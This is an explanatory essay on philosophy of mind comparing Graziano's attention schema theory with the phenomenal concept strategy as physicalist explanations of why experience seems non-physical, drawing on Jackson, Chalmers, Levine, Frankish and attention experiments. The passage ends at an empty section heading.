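# Attention schema theory and the phenomenal concept strategy: two physicalist explanations of why consciousness seems non-physical

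## The arguments against physicalism and two ways to answer them

Attention schema theory and the phenomenal concept strategy are two attempts to explain, in physical terms, why conscious experience does not seem physical. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano developed attention schema theory. A loose group of philosophers developed the phenomenal concept strategy, which goes back to Brian Loar's 1990 paper "Phenomenal States"; Daniel Stoljar named it. Graziano and these philosophers start from physicalism, the view that everything, including experience, is physical or fixed by physical facts. (Many authors call this view "materialism.") They look for the source of the puzzle in how people represent their own mental states.

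Experience here means phenomenal consciousness. A creature is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be that creature. A mental state, such as seeing a vivid green or feeling deep regret, is conscious in this sense when there is something it is like to be in it. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguishes experience from abilities that are also called consciousness, such as telling stimuli apart, reporting information and controlling behaviour (*Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, 2003). He calls the problems of explaining these abilities the easy problems, because it is enough to find a mechanism that performs them. The hard problem is to explain why all this activity comes with experience, when it seems that it might have gone on without any.

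### Three arguments

Frank Jackson (1982) posed the most famous problem for physicalism in *The Qualia Problem*. He first describes Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups and, after someone shuffles them, sorts them into the same two groups again. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees one. Researchers might learn everything about the cones in his eyes and about his brain and still not know what the extra colour looks like to him. Jackson then makes the same point with ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white monitor. She acquires all the physical information about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson thinks it is obvious that she will learn something when she leaves the room, which would mean that some information is not physical.

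A reply to the philosopher Paul Churchland gave him the occasion to set the argument out in steps, and Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, has it as follows:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Even so, there is something about other people that she does not yet know, since she finds it out when she leaves the room.
3. Therefore there are truths about other people which escape the physicalist story.

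Jackson uses "physical" broadly, to cover completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, together with every causal and functional fact that follows from them. He also answers some quick objections. His claim is that Mary does not know what seeing red is like, whether or not she can imagine it, and that better reasoning would not have helped her. The knowledge that matters concerns other people's experiences. A physicalist can accept that Mary could not have known facts about her own experience of red before she had one, because there were no such facts. The problem for the physicalist is her discovery that other people's experiences had a feature all along that she had missed. Jackson admits that he cannot prove the premises and claims only that they are highly plausible. He has since given up the argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he holds that in our world one could in principle work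 out the redness of red things from enough physical information, however much it seems otherwise.

Zombies put the same pressure on physicalism from another side. A zombie, in the philosophers' sense, is an imagined creature physically identical to a conscious person, molecule for molecule, but without experience. It walks and talks exactly as the person does. There is little reason to think that any exist, and Chalmers allows that the laws of nature probably rule them out. His argument requires only that the idea hold together:

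1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If they are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. Therefore consciousness is not physical.

Something is metaphysically possible if it could have existed, perhaps in a universe with different laws. Chalmers, borrowing an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, says that if God could have made a world physically like ours but without experience, then God still had work to do after making the physical things in our world. Another version of the argument uses "inverts", physical duplicates whose experiences differ from the originals'. For example, an invert might see red where the original sees green.

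Joseph Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) presents a deliberately weakened version of an argument by Kripke. It compares two statements, "heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibers" (C-fibers are a kind of nerve fiber, and the stock example in this literature). On Kripke's theory, each statement is necessarily true if it is true at all, yet both seem easy to imagine being false. For heat, this impression is mistaken, because we are really imagining some other phenomenon that feels warm and makes mercury expand. The same explanation doesn't work for pain, since anything that feels like pain is pain.

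Levine attributes this difference to what the two statements explain. Before people knew what heat was, they thought of it as whatever plays a certain causal role, and physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules could play that role. Pain has a causal role too. When a sharp object breaks the skin, nerve endings excite the C-fibres and the person pulls away. But the concept of pain also includes how pain feels, and nothing about C-fibres makes their firing fit that feeling better than any other. Levine calls this the explanatory gap. If nobody knows what about C-fibres accounts for the feeling, nobody knows how similar to us another creature must be to share it. Levine's example is aliens who act just as we do but have hydraulic valves in place of C-fibres.

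Levine says that his argument does not show that materialism is false. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has grown more doubtful in his later work that physicalism can meet the demand for explanation, so he and Jackson seem to have moved in opposite directions.

### From a gap in knowledge to a gap in reality

These arguments share a form that is easier to see with some notation. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) uses P for the complete microphysical truth about the universe, an enormous sentence that gives the fundamental properties of every fundamental physical thing across space and time. Q is any truth about phenomenal consciousness, such as that somebody is conscious or that I am experiencing a certain shade of blue.

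Mary can know P, all the physical truths, reason perfectly, and still not know Q, a truth about what it is like to see red. This suggests that the conditional "if P, then Q" (P ⊃ Q) is not a priori, meaning that nobody could know it by reasoning alone. To conceive of a zombie world is to conceive of P & ~Q, where P is true and Q is false. In these terms, Levine is asking why Q is the case, given that P is.

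These are all epistemic gaps, meaning gaps in what people can know, conceive or explain. To get from these to a conclusion about the world, an opponent of physicalism has to add a premise, which differs from one argument to the next.

| Argument | Gap in knowledge | Further step to a gap in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | Q does not follow from P by reasoning alone | If so, Q states a fact over and above the physical facts |
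| Zombies | P & ~Q is conceivable | If so, P & ~Q is metaphysically possible |
| Explanatory gap | No physical account explains why Q holds | If so, consciousness is not physical |

The zombie row shows most clearly why physicalists cannot accept the further step. They must hold that P necessitates every truth, so that no possible world has all our physical facts but lacks our experiences. If P & ~Q is possible, there is such a world. Levine himself declined to take the step in the last row.

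A physicalist can reject both the middle and right-hand columns of the table, or accept the middle column and reject only the right-hand one. Chalmers calls the first group type-A materialists. They deny that any gap between physical and phenomenal knowledge survives reflection. On their view, zombies turn out to be incoherent, Mary gains at most an ability when she leaves her room, and nothing remains to explain once scientists have explained what the brain does. They like to cite vitalism, the old belief that life needs a special non-physical ingredient, as an earlier mystery that dissolved. Chalmers answers that vitalists doubted whether a physical mechanism could produce growth or reproduction, but did not usually think that life involved something further once the mechanism was known. He seems to me right about the history, though a type-A materialist may still say that consciousness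 is the first case in which people have mistakenly thought that something further remains.

Type-B physicalism accepts the gap in knowledge but denies that it shows a gap in reality. The usual model is water and H2O. The two concepts differ, and people had to discover by experiment that they refer to the same thing, but Kripke argued that "water is H2O" is still true in every possible world. Perhaps P ⊃ Q is also necessary without being a priori, though Kripke did not think so. If it is, Mary learns an old fact in a new way when she leaves her room, and zombies are conceivable but impossible.

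Type-B physicalism is attractive, but the comparison with water is its weak point. Chalmers argues that Mary could work out which stuff is water from a full physical description of the world, because being water just means having a certain structure and behaviour. She could not work out Q in the same way. The type-B physicalist therefore has to treat the link between brain and experience as a basic principle that nobody can derive from anything deeper, while insisting that it is an identity and not a further law of nature. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker have challenged this contrast by denying that even truths about water follow a priori from physics. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, agrees with them that scientists defend identities as the best explanation of the evidence, without deriving them in this way. But many type-B physicalists concede that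 experience is a special case, and the phenomenal concept strategy was developed largely to explain what makes it special.

Philosophers have not settled on either kind of reply. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, cites a survey of professional philosophers, published in 2014, in which 56% endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27% rejected it. In the same survey, 36% said zombies are conceivable but not metaphysically possible (the type-B answer), and 16% said they are inconceivable (the type-A answer).

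### Explaining the gap and explaining the belief

Theories of consciousness also differ on whether phenomenal consciousness exists. Phenomenal realists say that it does. Illusionists say that phenomenal consciousness, as we ordinarily conceive it, only seems to exist. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, illustrates the options with a man who appears to move objects by thought. One could revise physics to make room for his powers, accept the powers and explain them by known forces such as electromagnetism, or conclude that he has no such powers and try to find out how he does the trick. Dualists, who hold that experience is non-physical, take the first approach to consciousness, most physicalists take the second, and illusionists take the third.

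Frankish distinguishes his view from a milder one, held by many physicalists, that feelings are real but introspection makes them seem private or indescribable when they are not. He calls the milder view weak illusionism, and says it could equally be called weak realism. He defends strong illusionism, which holds that experiences have no felt qualities at all, physical or otherwise. On this view, people still have sensory states and are aware of them, but the awareness is partial and distorted, and it leads them to attribute qualities to those states that the states lack. The illusion cannot itself be felt, or there would still be a real feeling to explain.

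An illusionist therefore has to explain why people believe what they do about consciousness, and in a way so does everyone else. Chalmers calls the general task the meta-problem, the problem of explaining why we judge that consciousness is hard to explain. A solution has to explain a set of "problem intuitions", which are dispositions to judge, for instance, that brain processes could never account for experience, that consciousness is non-physical, that Mary learns something, or that a zombie is conceivable. The explanation must not mention consciousness, so it cannot be that people find consciousness puzzling because they have noticed that it is puzzling. Since judgements and reports are things people do, the meta-problem is officially one of the easy problems, and a dualist can work on it as well as a physicalist.

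Frankish and Chalmers disagree about what a solution to the meta-problem would achieve. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what could justify continued confidence in phenomenal consciousness once someone has explained away all our intuitions about it. Chalmers replies that each of us has evidence of our own consciousness that an explanation of our reports does not remove. I do not see how either could persuade the other without independent grounds. Someone who thinks this first-person evidence is beyond question will regard any debunking of it as a mistake, while an illusionist will regard that certainty as part of what needs debunking.

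Physicalists can thus use psychological explanation in two different ways, which Chalmers distinguishes. In his 2006 paper, he argues against type-B physicalists who accept that we are conscious and that there is a gap between physical and phenomenal truths, and who hope to explain why the gap exists by facts about our psychology. He sets aside a related type-A strategy, which uses psychology to explain why we have false beliefs or mistaken intuitions about consciousness. An extreme version would explain why we think we are conscious when we are not. A more moderate version would explain why we think Mary gains new knowledge when she does not.

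The phenomenal concept strategy, in its usual form, tries to explain a real gap. Its supporters hold that we think of experiences through special concepts, which pick out physical states but leave us unable to see that those states are physical. Attention schema theory can provisionally be classed as an attempt to explain a mistaken belief. Graziano holds that the brain relies on a simplified model of its own attention, and that inaccuracies in this model convince us that we have a non-physical inner experience.

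A type-B physicalist has to explain how Mary can really be ignorant of something if everything is physical. Someone who thinks Mary only seems to learn something has the easier task of explaining why it seems so, but must then persuade people that they are wrong about what seems to be the most obvious fact of their lives.

Graziano's classification is provisional because commentators disagree about it. Chalmers counts him among those who have held or explored illusionist views, but notes that he has resisted the label. Black lists him with the scientists who are both physicalists and realists about consciousness. The classification of the phenomenal concept strategy is not quite settled either. Chalmers points out that an illusionist could adopt it by saying that Mary learns nothing when she leaves her room, and that the peculiarities of phenomenal concepts explain why we are so sure she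 does. Even a type-B physicalist may doubt that the conceptual gap makes people feel that experience is non-physical. One defender of orthodox physicalism calls that explanation "highly implausible" in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*.

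## How an attention schema leads a brain to claim experience

*Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) begins with a man, Bob, who looks at a red apple and reports that, besides seeing it, he has a subjective experience of its redness. Whatever experience turns out to be, Bob can say this only because a wider network that handles thoughts and concepts drives a speech network, which drives the nerves that control his speech muscles. His brain must contain information that describes him as having an experience, or he could neither think nor say that he has one. Attention schema theory is a hypothesis about where this information comes from and what it is for.

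### From the apple to the claim

The first half of the explanation is ordinary neuroscience. Light from the apple reaches Bob's eyes, and his visual system builds a model of the apple. A model here is a set of information carried by a pattern of neural activity. It describes the apple's shape, position and colour in simplified form. For example, the apple reflects a complicated spectrum of light, which the eyes and brain compress into the simpler property we call colour. Bob has little control over this process and cannot decide to see a banana instead.

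The signals for the apple compete with the signals for everything else in view. In neuroscience, attention is the process that strengthens some signals and weakens their competitors, so that the stronger signals have more influence on the rest of the brain. A bright or sudden stimulus can capture attention (exogenous attention), or the brain can direct it (endogenous attention). If the apple's signals win the competition, they spread to the systems for speech, movement, memory and decision (Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues, 2019, *Toward a standard model of consciousness*).

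By this point Bob can say that the apple is red, but not yet that he experiences red, because nothing described so far gives his brain information about experience. Graziano (2019), in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, points to blindsight, a condition in which people can process visual information and make claims about what is in front of them without reporting any visual experience. He proposes that the missing information comes from a model of attention. While the apple's signals gain strength, Bob's brain also builds an attention schema, which is a description of his attention to the apple.

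Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, uses the sentence "I am aware of X" to show how the schema fits with the brain's other models. A model of the self supplies the "I", the attention schema supplies the "am aware of", and the visual model of the apple supplies the "X". Higher cognition, which includes systems such as working memory that hold and manipulate information, draws on all three models, and the speech network puts some of the result into words. When Bob says "I have an experience of red", the red comes from the visual model. The schema contributes only the information that he is having an experience, which is the same when he is aware of a birdsong or a memory.

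Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness* that the schema adds one more piece of information to what the brain already has about the apple, much as the colour system adds the information that the apple is red. On their account, the visual information about the apple never enters the schema, so they reject the reading that information becomes conscious by entering it.

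### Why a controller needs a simplified model

Graziano studied the brain's model of the arm for many years and modeled his theory of consciousness on it. This arm schema is part of the body schema, a continuously updated model of the whole body. It includes the arm's size, weight and joints, its current movement, and the likely effect of a command to move it. It lets you say where your arm is with your eyes closed. It leaves out the shape of the bones and the proteins that make muscles contract, because those details don't help you reach for a cup. The schema can also differ from the actual arm. For example, it may persist after an amputation as a phantom limb.

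The brain does not model everything it contains. It apparently has no model of its own complicated, constantly changing blood flow, for instance, so people know about that flow only from science. The brain models the arm because it has to control it. Engineers likewise usually give a control system a model of the thing it controls. The brain's model can't use much processing, because the brain has a limited amount to spare. *The attention schema theory* (Webb and Graziano, 2015) describes what happens when the model fails, as when someone's arm is under anaesthetic. The person can still move the arm, but clumsily, because the brain cannot register where it is or what has pushed it.

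The brain also has to control attention, which moves from place to place, narrows and spreads, and can settle on a thought as well as an object. A useful model of attention would track where it is, how intense it is, whether a distractor is drawing some of it away, and how it will probably affect memory and action. Wilterson and colleagues compare a flash capturing your attention to somebody shoving your arm, which moves it without any need for an internal model. They compare directing your own attention to reaching. They think the same sort of model also helps people predict each other, since someone attending to something is more likely to act on it or remember it.

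Chalmers has suggested that the claim of experience might come from a more general schema, one for representation as such, rather than from a model of attention. Graziano replies that reports of experience accompany attention, not every representation in the brain. A model counts as an arm schema because it tracks the arm, and by the same standard the information behind our reports of experience is a model of attention. This reply depends entirely on how well awareness tracks attention, which experiments have to determine.

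### What is left when the mechanism is taken out

Nobody has yet read the contents of an attention schema from a brain, so Graziano works out what one would contain by imagining how to design it. He starts with a textbook account of attention and removes the information the brain doesn't need. He first removes neurons, synapses, excitation and inhibition. Then he removes the bottom-up and top-down pathways, the networks that link the frontal and parietal lobes, and deeper structures such as the thalamus. He also removes psychologists' distinctions, such as the one between overt attention, when the eyes move to the target, and covert attention, when they stay still.

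The simplified model depicts attention as a vague something inside a person that can take hold of things, such as an apple or the thought that 2 + 2 = 4. In the model, when this something takes hold of a thing, the person understands it, finds it vivid, and can react to it or remember it later. The model gives the something a rough location inside the body, but no substance or working parts. Graziano concludes that if a machine uses attention, models it in this simplified way and bases its claims about itself on that model, it ought to claim that it has a non-physical inner experience of objects.

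The exercise gives a persuasive reason why experience should seem to be a kind of inner possession, and why that possession should seem to extend to sights, sounds and sums. It explains less about the quality that Levine and Jackson had in mind. The claim "something in me has taken hold of red" does not include the claim "red looks a certain way that no description could convey". Graziano locates the particular quality of an experience where the schema and the sensory model meet, and he says that the theory, which addresses what experiences have in common, does not address what makes them so different from one another. A full account would therefore also have to explain why red seems indescribable, using either the visual model or its combination with the schema.

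### Knowing better and still believing

Graziano distinguishes beliefs people hold intellectually from beliefs that rest on the brain's automatic models. His example is a girl pretending to be a puppy, who barks, crawls on all fours and says she is one. Her brain must contain the information that she is a puppy, since she says so, but it also contains much that conflicts with it. She has a human body schema, she can see her hands, she remembers eating breakfast with a spoon, and she knows that she is playing. Graziano calls her claim superficial knowledge.

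Now suppose that somebody could rewrite all this, giving her a puppy's body schema, altering what she sees and remembers to match, and deleting the information that she made it up. She would then take it as fact that she was a puppy. If a listener pointed out that puppies do not understand English, she might follow the argument and accept intellectually that she was mistaken. But she would still believe intuitively that she was a puppy, because she has no control over the models behind that belief.

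Attention schema theory predicts that people who accept it will still find the same ethereal experience when they introspect. Accepting the theory may change what they say about consciousness, but it does not change the attention schema, which the brain builds automatically. Similarly, someone who knows that colour is a compressed version of a spectrum still sees an apple as red.

Many cultures have pictured the mind as an energy-like substance that lives in the body, streams out through the eyes and can act on objects. Most educated people have dropped this picture, but Graziano and colleagues cite experiments in which people who denied believing in beams from the eyes still behaved, measurably, as though they did. Graziano and colleagues think that belief in a non-physical experience is another part of the same picture. They suggest it has lasted longer because it makes no prediction about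 outside objects, so nobody can test it as Benjamin Franklin tested mesmerism.

The persistence of the intuition does not favour attention schema theory over its rivals, however. Realists about experience also expect people to keep believing they have experience after hearing the argument, because on the realist view they do have it. The puppy example shows only that a person's continued conviction, however strong, is compatible with the theory.

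### Testing the link between awareness and attention

Graziano's group usually calls experience "awareness" and measures it by asking people what they saw. Experiments can test their theory's claims that awareness tracks attention and that it helps to control attention.

The best-known support for the first claim is inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice things in full view because they are attending to something else. A common objection is that we are aware of many things at the edge of vision while attending to what is in front of us. Graziano answers that people don't attend only to what they are looking at, and that covert attention constantly moves beyond the centre of gaze. Still, attention and awareness do not always coincide. In *Object-Based Attention Without Awareness*, Norman, Heywood and Kentridge (2013) continually masked pairs of objects so that participants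 could not see them, and found that attention still selected whole objects.

Graziano accepts cases of attention without awareness, because a model should sometimes miss what it models. But a phantom limb is the opposite mismatch, a model of an arm that isn't there, and its equivalent would be awareness without attention. Graziano says that nobody has convincingly shown this. *Conscious experience and emotion*, a theoretical paper from February 2026, makes the stronger claim that consciousness never occurs without attention and that apparent counterexamples come from misreading the data. That would support a close tie between awareness and attention, but it would slightly weaken the comparison with the arm, because awareness that never occurs without attention might be an effect of attention and not a model of it.

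The second claim helps to separate these possibilities. Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, compared attention to a cue that people saw with attention to one that they missed. In the first of three experiments, a white spot appeared for about 50 milliseconds to the left or right of where participants were looking, and then a ring masked it. Participants reported a spot on 30% of trials when the ring followed immediately and on 80% when it came 50 milliseconds later. Next, a slightly tilted line appeared on one side, and participants reported its tilt as fast as they could. People respond faster where their attention already is, so the time they saved when the line appeared on the same side as the spot measured how much attention the spot had drawn.

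The brain controls an arm less steadily without a schema of it, so the theory predicts that attention will be less steady without awareness. Researchers tested 75 people, 15 at each of five delays between 165 and 590 milliseconds. Attention to a spot that the mask left visible did not vary significantly across the delays (p = .61), but attention to a hidden spot varied a great deal (p = .000005). Awareness made no significant difference to the overall amount of attention, and at 270 milliseconds the hidden spot drew more attention than the visible one. This counts against the simple idea that people become aware of whatever gets the strongest signal.

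In the second experiment, with 75 new participants, Webb and colleagues made the spot a distractor by no longer asking whether people had seen it. Attention normally leaves a distractor and then briefly avoids its location, an automatic effect called inhibition of return. This avoidance appeared at 485 milliseconds when the timing of the mask let people see the spot, but when the timing hid the spot, attention only faded. In the third experiment, 26 people responded to a dot so faint that they saw it on some trials and missed it on others. The dot's contrast with the background affected their attention more when they missed it, just as a push has more effect on an arm that the brain cannot monitor.

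The results matched all three predictions, but the statistical evidence was not strong. Direct comparisons of the seen and unseen patterns gave p-values of .02, .02 and .03, and the first two experiments tested different people at each delay. Webb and colleagues say that the results do not prove the theory. They consider a rival explanation, that people who see a cue can decide how much attention to give it. They reply that inhibition of return does not involve a decision, and that the 50-millisecond interval in the third experiment is too short for one.

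The same laboratory followed this up with six experiments that separate captured attention from directed attention. Wilterson and colleagues used a ring as the cue. Half a second later, a tilted line appeared either at the ring's location or just to one side, and 70% of the time it was on the same side. The 28 participants who knew this rule were about 7 milliseconds faster at the ring's location, a sign of captured attention, and about 9 milliseconds faster on the likely side than on the unlikely one, a sign of directed attention. Another 25 participants, who never noticed the rule, also showed both effects, at about 14 and 10 milliseconds. The experimenters then hid the ring by giving it the same colour as the mask. Attention still went to the ring, but people were worse at shifting it to the likely side. The theory predicts this, because a controller cannot adjust attention without a record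 of where it has gone.

Some results from other laboratories are consistent with these findings. Wilterson and colleagues cite an experiment by Tsushima and others (2006) in which people were better at keeping their attention off a distractor when they were aware of it. Baier, Goller and Ansorge (2020), in *Awareness and Stimulus-Driven Spatial Attention as Independent Processes*, also used masks to vary what people saw, and separately varied whether an item of a unique colour captured their attention. The independence stated in their title is consistent with Wilterson's finding about captured attention, but harder to reconcile with Webb's third experiment, in which awareness changed how strongly a stimulus captured attention.

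These experiments make a fair case that awareness and the control of attention go together, but global workspace theory may also explain the results. According to that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so a supporter could say that an unseen cue fails to reach the systems that direct attention. Reaction times also cannot show whether the attention schema, if there is one, describes attention as an ethereal grasp of objects. Attention schema theory's explanation of our beliefs about experience depends on that description.

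### Looking for the schema in the brain

The group proposes that the brain builds the schema in the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. *Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention* (2016) reports an MRI experiment in which participants were aware of a stimulus in one condition and unaware of it in another, although it drew a similar amount of attention in both. Awareness was associated with activity in networks that overlap the temporoparietal junction. Morales and colleagues objected in 2017 that the experiment had not controlled attention well enough. In his reply, *The temporoparietal junction and awareness* (2018), Graziano agreed that attention behaves differently without awareness, and his theory implies that removing awareness always changes attention in some way. But he argued that experimenters can roughly equate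 the level of attention, and that any remaining imbalance probably does not explain the result.

Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021), in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, looked more directly for a representation of attention. Participants in a brain scanner read stories in which either they or another person attended to an object. In some stories the person chose to attend, and in others the object caught their attention. The pattern of activity in the left temporoparietal junction differed according to which kind of attention a story described. This is closer to the evidence the theory needs, but people may not use the same model to understand a story about attention as they use to control their own.

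The region is also active in many other tasks. In *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016) scanned people during five tasks that probed attention, memory and social understanding. One part of the right temporoparietal junction was active in all five, so activity there is weak evidence for any one function. Graziano has since written that the location does not matter to his argument, and that the brain might build the model elsewhere or across many areas.

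### From silence about the physical to belief in the non-physical

Graziano credits the philosopher François Kammerer with a question about the last step of the theory. The stripped-down schema contains no information about neurons or weight, but it does not represent attention as lacking them. So why do people insist that experience has no physical substance, when they could have taken it to be something whose size, weight and hardness they happen not to know?

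Part of Graziano's answer is that a property can be irrelevant to a thing as well as unknown. When someone taps you on the shoulder, your brain's model of the touch includes its location, pressure and duration, and perhaps the texture of the fingertip. It includes nothing about taste, not even the information that taste is absent. You therefore treat taste as irrelevant to the touch, not as a property you have yet to discover. Graziano argues that the schema similarly leads people to think of experience as something to which weight, texture and smell do not apply.

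This answers part of Kammerer's question. If someone asks whether the touch was salty, you will say that it wasn't, not that you couldn't tell. So a model that cannot represent a property can lead to a confident denial of that property. The answer also explains why people do not think of their arms as ethereal. The arm schema leaves out bones and proteins, but it includes size and weight, so the arm already seems to be a physical object with more to learn about it.

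Graziano's reply works best under his own definition of "non-physical", which is that one cannot push on an experience, scratch it or weigh it. Jackson's and Chalmers's arguments rely on a stronger intuition, that no physical process could be an experience or explain one. The irrelevance of properties like weight and hardness to experience does not seem enough to produce that intuition. The tempo of a dance has no hardness, and nobody thinks it is more than physical. People also hear a sound as having a location, pitch and loudness but no weight or texture, yet few of them find it incredible that sound is a vibration in the air.

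A further difficulty with the comparison to taste is that physical properties are apparently not as foreign to our intuitive model of the mind as taste is to touch. Graziano holds that the schema represents one physical property, a location roughly inside the body, and he compares the result to a ghost, which occupies space but has no other physical attributes. On this description, experience has a position in physical space, whereas a touch has no position on any scale of tastes. The old picture of the mind as something that flows from the eyes and moves objects gives it still more physical properties. People who held that picture had evidently asked what the mind was made of and answered that it was something like energy.

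Graziano could strengthen his reply by comparing how people learn about sound with how they learn about their own attention. Someone who hears a sound can also put a hand on the loudspeaker and feel it shake, which connects the sound with what they know about moving objects. No other sense gives people a second view of their own attention. They have the schema's description and, if they have studied neuroscience, perhaps a description in terms of neurons, but nothing in ordinary experience connects the two. That would explain why people find it hard to see that both describe the same thing, though not why so many are sure that the two descriptions are of different things.

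## How a phenomenal concept is supposed to work

Someone with a headache who has read some neuroscience can think about her state in two ways. She can think that certain cells in her brain are firing, or she can attend to how her head feels and think "this pain". The second thought uses a phenomenal concept. A concept is a part of a thought, as a word is part of a sentence, and a phenomenal concept is one a person uses to think of an experience in terms of what it is like. Supporters of the phenomenal concept strategy hold that both thoughts are about the same physical state, and that she can't see that they are because of the way "this pain" picks out that state.

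### Two concepts of one thing

People often have two concepts of one thing without knowing it. In *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, Block describes a man who learned the name "Paderewski" twice, has forgotten how, and believes that it belongs to two famous people. He has two "mental files" on one person, so he would learn something from being told that "Paderewski is Paderewski". A physicalist can easily accept this.

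Usually, though, two concepts of one thing pick it out by different properties. We can think of Venus as the evening star or as the morning star. Block calls such a property a metaphysical mode of presentation, as opposed to the cognitive mode of presentation, which is what the thinker grasps. J.J.C. Smart wrote in 1959 that he thought Max Black had first pointed out to him the problem this causes for physicalists about pain. If "this pain" picks out a brain state by how it feels, the feel looks like a further property of that state. The physicalist can reply that this property is also physical, but that is a second identity, as surprising as the first, and it raises the question of which property lets us pick out the feel. The physicalist seems to face either a regress or a non-physical property. A good account of phenomenal concepts therefore has to explain how "this pain" can refer to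 a brain state without relying on another property that is just as puzzling as pain.

Chalmers gives the strategy a general form. A supporter proposes a thesis, C, which attributes certain psychological features to human beings, and then has to show three things:

1. C is true, so people really have these features.
2. C explains why people face a gap between physical and phenomenal knowledge.
3. C itself has a physical explanation, at least in principle.

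The demand for a physical explanation is the least obvious of these. If phenomenal concepts create the gap, but nobody can explain in physical terms how a brain comes to have them, then the gap has only moved from experiences to our concepts of them. A dualist can then say that we have these concepts because our experiences are non-physical. Chalmers points out that some supporters, including Loar, don't say whether the features they describe have a physical explanation. He thinks that no version of C can both explain the gap and be explained physically.

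If C says that people have concepts that refer to experiences, nobody can explain C physically without first explaining experience, and the strategy makes no progress. Chalmers therefore lets supporters state C in terms of quasi-phenomenal concepts, which people use in circumstances associated with certain kinds of perception and introspection, whether or not the concepts refer to any experience.

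Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, similarly distinguish two ways of describing phenomenal concepts. In first-person terms, a phenomenal concept is like the one I am using now to think about *this* experience. A third-person description mentions only what the concept does, for example that people apply it directly when they are in certain perceptual states. They offer third-person descriptions as empirical claims about how people think, not as definitions that a user of the concept has to know. They also assume that a thought can be about something without any help from experience, since otherwise the concepts would be as puzzling as the experiences.

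### Recognizing an experience

Loar proposed that phenomenal concepts are recognitional concepts, like the one you use to spot a certain kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing its name or biology. When someone thinks "this pain", she classes a state she is in with others of its kind, without drawing on any theory. She can be very good at this without knowing that she is recognizing a state of her neurons, just as a hiker may not realize that the cactus she recognizes is the one she has read about in a botany book.

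The hiker, however, recognizes the cactus by the visual experience it typically causes in her. Causing that experience is a further property of the cactus, of the kind that leads to Black's objection. Loar holds that a person's concept of her pain involves no such further property, because the property it refers to also serves as its mode of presentation. Carruthers and Veillet, describing this family of views, add that the concept must be *purely* recognitional, meaning that it has no ties to other concepts or beliefs. We recognize red things on sight too, but the concept of red is tied to other concepts, such as that of a surface, and our beliefs about the lighting affect our judgements of what is red.

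In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau doubts that recognition can settle what a concept refers to. Two people could be disposed to recognize exactly the same birds even though one is thinking of a particular bird and the other of its species. Also, if a concept referred to whatever its owner recognizes as falling under it, she could never misapply it. But people seem able to misjudge even their own sensations, as when someone expecting a burn briefly mistakes the touch of an ice cube for heat.

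Carruthers once held the recognitional view himself, and he explains why he dropped it in the blog post *3. Reducing the Phenomenal*. When Mary first sees colour, she can think, "So this is what it is like to see color." She can't be recognizing anything, because a person can recognize only what she has met before. A defender of Loar might reply that the first encounter gives her the capacity and later encounters exercise it, as one look at a cactus may let you recognize another. This is a reasonable account of how she acquires a lasting concept, but it leaves open what makes her first thought a thought about the experience of colour, since no recognition has yet taken place.

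Another difficulty comes from Katalin Balog's example of Yogis, people who can directly recognize certain of their brain states even though being in those states feels like nothing. Chalmers argues that a Yogi's concept of such a state would be nothing like our phenomenal concepts. Suppose Yogis call one of these states a "flurg". For them, a flurg is whatever brain state normally triggers the judgement "flurg", so once they identify that state, they have no questions left about flurgs. But if we identified the brain state that triggers our judgements about the look of red, we would still wonder what that look is. Recognition alone therefore doesn't seem enough to produce the gap.

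Loar can answer that pain presents itself by its feel, while a Yogi's state does not. But then presentation by feel is what explains the gap, and it is the part of the account that most needs a physical explanation.

### Two kinds of reasoning

Christopher Hill, developing a suggestion by Thomas Nagel, explains the gap by arguing that phenomenal and physical concepts belong to separate faculties and play separate roles in thought (as Chalmers summarizes the view). For instance, introspection prompts the thought "this pain", which may lead someone to remember an earlier pain or dread the next one. The thought that C-fibres are firing comes from instruments and textbooks and leads to predictions about nerves. Reasoning with one concept never leads a person to the other, so Hill expects people to find a gap even if both concepts refer to the same thing.

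Carruthers and Veillet think that all versions of the strategy depend on what they call conceptual isolation. No description in physical or functional terms implies that a phenomenal concept applies, so a person can accept any such description and intelligibly add that *this* might still be missing. They define isolation strictly, to mean that phenomenal concepts have no conceptual connection to non-phenomenal ones. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) requires less. Balog allows that the concept I apply to my own pain has conceptual links with the one I apply to yours, and perhaps with other mental concepts, as long as nobody can use these links to rule out zombies by reasoning alone. Her version is easier to believe, because it would be odd if someone could think "this pain" and have no idea that it was the kind of thing other people have.

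Separate roles explain why a person might miss an identity, but they don't explain as well why she would keep resisting it once she knows of it. Block's man can merge his files once he learns that there is only one Paderewski, whereas people who accept that pain is brain activity often still find the idea strange. Hill could reply that faculties don't merge as files do, since no amount of reading will make introspection present a pain as the firing of C-fibres. But a dualist could accept everything Hill says about the two roles and still hold that "this pain" refers to something non-physical. Hill's account may be enough for his purposes, because he wants to show that the gap is compatible with physicalism, and he can look elsewhere for reasons to believe physicalism.

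### Pointing at an experience

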